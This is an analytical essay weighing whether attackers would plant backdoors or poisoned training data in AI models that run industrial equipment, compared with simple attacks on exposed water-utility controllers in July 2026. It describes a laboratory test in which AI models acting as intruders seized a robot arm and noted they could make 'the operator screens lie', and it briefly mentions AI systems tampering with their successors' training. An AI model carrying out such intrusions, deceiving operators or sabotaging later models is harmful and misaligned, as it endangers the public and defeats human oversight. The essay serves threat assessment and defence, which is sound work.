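An attacker can stop a water pump without planting a fault in a neural network. In July 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in several US states through controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Hiding a fault in an AI system takes far more work, so it makes sense only for an attacker who benefits from concealment.

### The attacks of July 2026

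The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the water attacks in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from 30 July. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers connected to small Rockwell Automation controllers, changed the devices' network addresses and set passwords that locked the owners out. Some utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment, and the effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

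In the CNN report *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*, Lyngaas (2026) called the hacks "not complicated". Some utilities told customers to boil their water or switched to manual operation, but none reported contamination. In Minnesota, the attackers targeted more than 30 systems and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems nationally in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. That figure includes attempts as well as disruptions.

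People noticed these attacks quickly, because an operator who can't log in to a controller knows that something is wrong. The intruders struck Minnesota on a Sunday night and Monday morning, Wisconsin officials detected activity at their facilities that Monday, and the FBI and EPA published their notice on Thursday. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that plant staff responded swiftly and isolated the affected systems.

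At least one organisation also found that the control logic at several of its sites had changed, which was less obvious than the rest of the campaign. Mondaq also summarises a broader CISA advisory about related attacks, in which intruders falsified operators' displays and disabled alarms. Attackers can therefore sometimes conceal an attack by conventional means, as Stuxnet's makers did, without tampering with an AI system.

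The British case has less official confirmation. The Telegraph, citing its own sources, reported that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a power plant for four days in July. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* describes the site as a small gas generator. A government spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*, said the wider energy system was never at risk. The government has not published how the attackers got in or when the operator noticed, but an operator is unlikely to miss a generator shutting down.

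US officials treated Iran as a suspect in the water attacks but did not formally blame it. Two hacking groups linked to Iran later claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

### AI models in an industrial laboratory

That article mainly covers laboratory tests on physical equipment, which the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026. The company built an imitation factory in Virginia, isolated from other networks, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. It set eight objectives for AI models acting as intruders, and the models met all of them. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer network. In another, a model found the robot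 arm, took administrative control and moved it.

The models received the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no engineering documents. They mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. When one of them edited the wrong version of an operator's screen, it looked up which version the control room was using and changed that one. It also found a gateway with open connections to 14 devices, and noted that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie". This was the model's own assessment, and the test did not deceive a real operator about a real process.

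A person had to approve every exploit and every physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study. The report also describes firewalls and separated networks that delayed or blocked some actions, a controller that at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting that kept a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found a way around the defences.

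These results are preliminary. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that Booz Allen chose the goals and the environment and did not name the models, and that the results need independent replication. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company sells products that defend against AI attackers, so it also has a commercial interest in the threat. But the central finding is modest. The models exploited old weaknesses (default passwords and unauthenticated protocols) faster than a team of specialists normally would.

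Other evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes defensive research in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant in much less time than usual. In a real intrusion that the security company Dragos reported in May, an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to the controllers, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached them.

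If AI makes open attacks easier, attackers will need a stronger reason to put the extra effort into hidden sabotage. AI may also make hidden sabotage easier, since an AI agent found the central idea of Lazarus. But hidden sabotage can involve delays that a faster attacker can't shorten. Someone who poisons public text has to wait until a developer trains a model on it, releases the model and persuades customers to install it, while someone who breaks into an exposed controller can act the same day.

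### What concealment gains

Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught attacking American companies risks diplomatic costs and retaliation. An open attack already offers some deniability, and US officials investigating the water attacks were wary of false flags, in which one attacker imitates another. A hidden fault can offer more deniability because people may not realise there was an attack. For example, if a pump burns out because of a badly written timer, the owner may assume the programmer made a mistake.

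A second advantage is that a government could plant a backdoor in peacetime and use it only in a crisis. An intruder in a plant's network would have to stay unnoticed in the meantime. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the long reconnaissance such attacks require gives defenders a chance to find the intruder. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no connection to its maker while it lies dormant, though an update to the model may remove it.

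Hidden sabotage can also damage trust in results. The Eurasia Review piece gives the hypothetical example of a factory that discovers an intrusion while its machines are running normally. Nobody can tell which parts it made to specification, so customers won't accept the goods in its warehouse. Similarly, discovering a backdoor in a network that inspects welds would cast doubt on every weld the network had passed, so the attacker would gain something even from being caught. Open attacks cause a milder version of this problem. After the July attacks, the FBI and EPA advised utilities to compare running programs with known good copies and to check backups for malicious logic before restoring them.

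Finally, one compromised model can reach every site that installs it. Simple attacks can spread widely too. Outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the water utilities, and the FBI and EPA warned that a method that works on one of a contractor's customers may work on the others. But the attackers had to get into each controller separately, whereas sites would install a compromised model themselves.

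### What it costs

The wide reach comes with a high risk of total failure. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer trains on an attacker's poisoned documents and a 30 per cent chance that the backdoor survives later training. At any one plant, there is a 20 per cent chance that engineers use the model for the relevant program, and a 30 per cent chance that the flaw then passes their tests. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of damage at a particular plant is

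0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0054

or about 1 in 185. The first two factors are common to all plants, so they don't average out. With 1,000 plants, the attacker has a 91 per cent chance of achieving nothing anywhere and a 9 per cent chance of affecting about 60. An intruder who changes a password on an exposed controller learns at once whether it worked.

The 60 plants may also not be the ones the attacker wants to damage. A popular model has users in the attacker's own country and in allied countries, where damage would be unwelcome and likely to lead to discovery. Stuxnet's makers aimed it at one plant, but it spread to computers around the world. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a state could limit the harm with a narrower trigger, which its agents inside the target organisation would place in the right files. But an agent with that much access might be able to damage the plant without a backdoor.

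An attacker also loses a backdoor once somebody finds it, because the developer can withdraw the model and every customer who switches to a clean one is safe from that backdoor. Simple methods are much more likely to keep working after they become public. EPA (2026) and three other agencies warned on 7 April that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting equipment at water systems, and in July attackers still found more than 100 systems exposed to the internet.

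### Which attackers would choose it

These drawbacks rule out most attackers. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminal groups because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They think terrorists are moderately likely to try, but would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Criminals, terrorists and hackers who want to make a political point all have little use for an attack that nobody recognises. The groups that claimed the Minnesota attack wanted the credit. Experts cited in Business Today's *Landmark hit* also saw the British shutdown as a demonstration, which would explain why the attackers chose a site that a government source called "less than a rounding error" in the grid's capacity.

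An insider, such as an engineer who trains a factory's person detector, already has access to the data and weights, so he can plant a fault with little effort. He would be an obvious suspect if he smashed the robot arm instead. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, since severe legal penalties deter some of them. They also list AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors, but judge that current models probably lack the ability.

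States seem the most likely attackers because they have strong strategic motives, large resources and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Fast16 is good evidence that at least one capable organisation, very probably a state, once thought it worth years of effort to introduce hidden errors into a computation. However, its target was unusual. A weapons programme depends on a few calculations and usually uses isolated networks, and a wrong answer can set it back years. Someone who only wants to cut off a town's water has no comparable reason to corrupt a model.

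### The dispute over likelihood

Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are currently unlikely to invest heavily in making AI models perform worse, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. Past state sabotage targeted military technology and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne think AI could plausibly become central to weapons and their development in the near future, and come to resemble critical infrastructure in strategic importance, in which case they would expect states to sabotage it. They regard simple backdoors as technically feasible already.

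In a commentary, Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that China is plausibly already researching attacks on AI systems for military use. It cites a Chinese doctrine of disabling an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a war, and close ties between civilian AI research and the armed forces. It also cites the Russian group Sandworm, which has attacked Ukrainian power systems since 2015. The argument about motive and ability is reasonable, but the commentary provides no evidence of an actual operation.

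Security practitioners who deal with companies' everyday risks tend to be more sceptical. Commenting on Microsoft's research, Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the term "sleeper agent" gives an attack on the model supply chain "a rather cinematic wardrobe". His colleague Gabrielle Hempel found the research concerning because companies are giving models the authority to run commands and interact with critical infrastructure. The two views are compatible, because Kirkwood was talking about how much evidence there is of a present threat and Hempel about how much damage a successful attack could do.

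Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Sabotaging an AI model is harder than most of these attacks, which suggests that it is rarer still, although Waterfall could count only attacks that somebody had recognised.

### What the absence of cases shows

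The value of this silence as evidence depends on how likely people would be to discover an attack if there had been one. Let *q* be the prior probability that hidden attacks of some kind have taken place, and *s* the chance that they would all have stayed undiscovered until now. If there had been no attacks, there would certainly be no confirmed cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that attacks have taken place, given that nobody has confirmed one, is

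*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

The table starts from a prior probability of 20 per cent in every row. All the figures are invented.

| What may have happened | Chance of no confirmed case | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| One open attack, with a 95% chance of discovery | 5% | about 1% |
| One hidden attack, with a 10% chance of discovery | 90% | about 18% |
| Twenty hidden attacks, each with a 10% chance of discovery | about 12% | about 3% |

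Finding no cases barely lowers the probability of a single well-hidden attack, but it greatly lowers the probability of a large campaign. The result for a campaign assumes that the chance of discovering one attack doesn't depend on whether others are discovered. If all twenty attacks used the same method and nobody knew how to recognise it, they would probably all stay hidden, and the last row would look more like the second.

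A discovery rate of 10 per cent may even be too high for the first few years, since nobody published an analysis of fast16 for about 20 years. But defectors, criminal charges and leaks like the one that revealed the name fast16 can also expose sabotage without anybody finding the fault in a machine. No comparable leak has yet exposed an operation to sabotage an AI model that controls machinery, which is slight further evidence against a large campaign.
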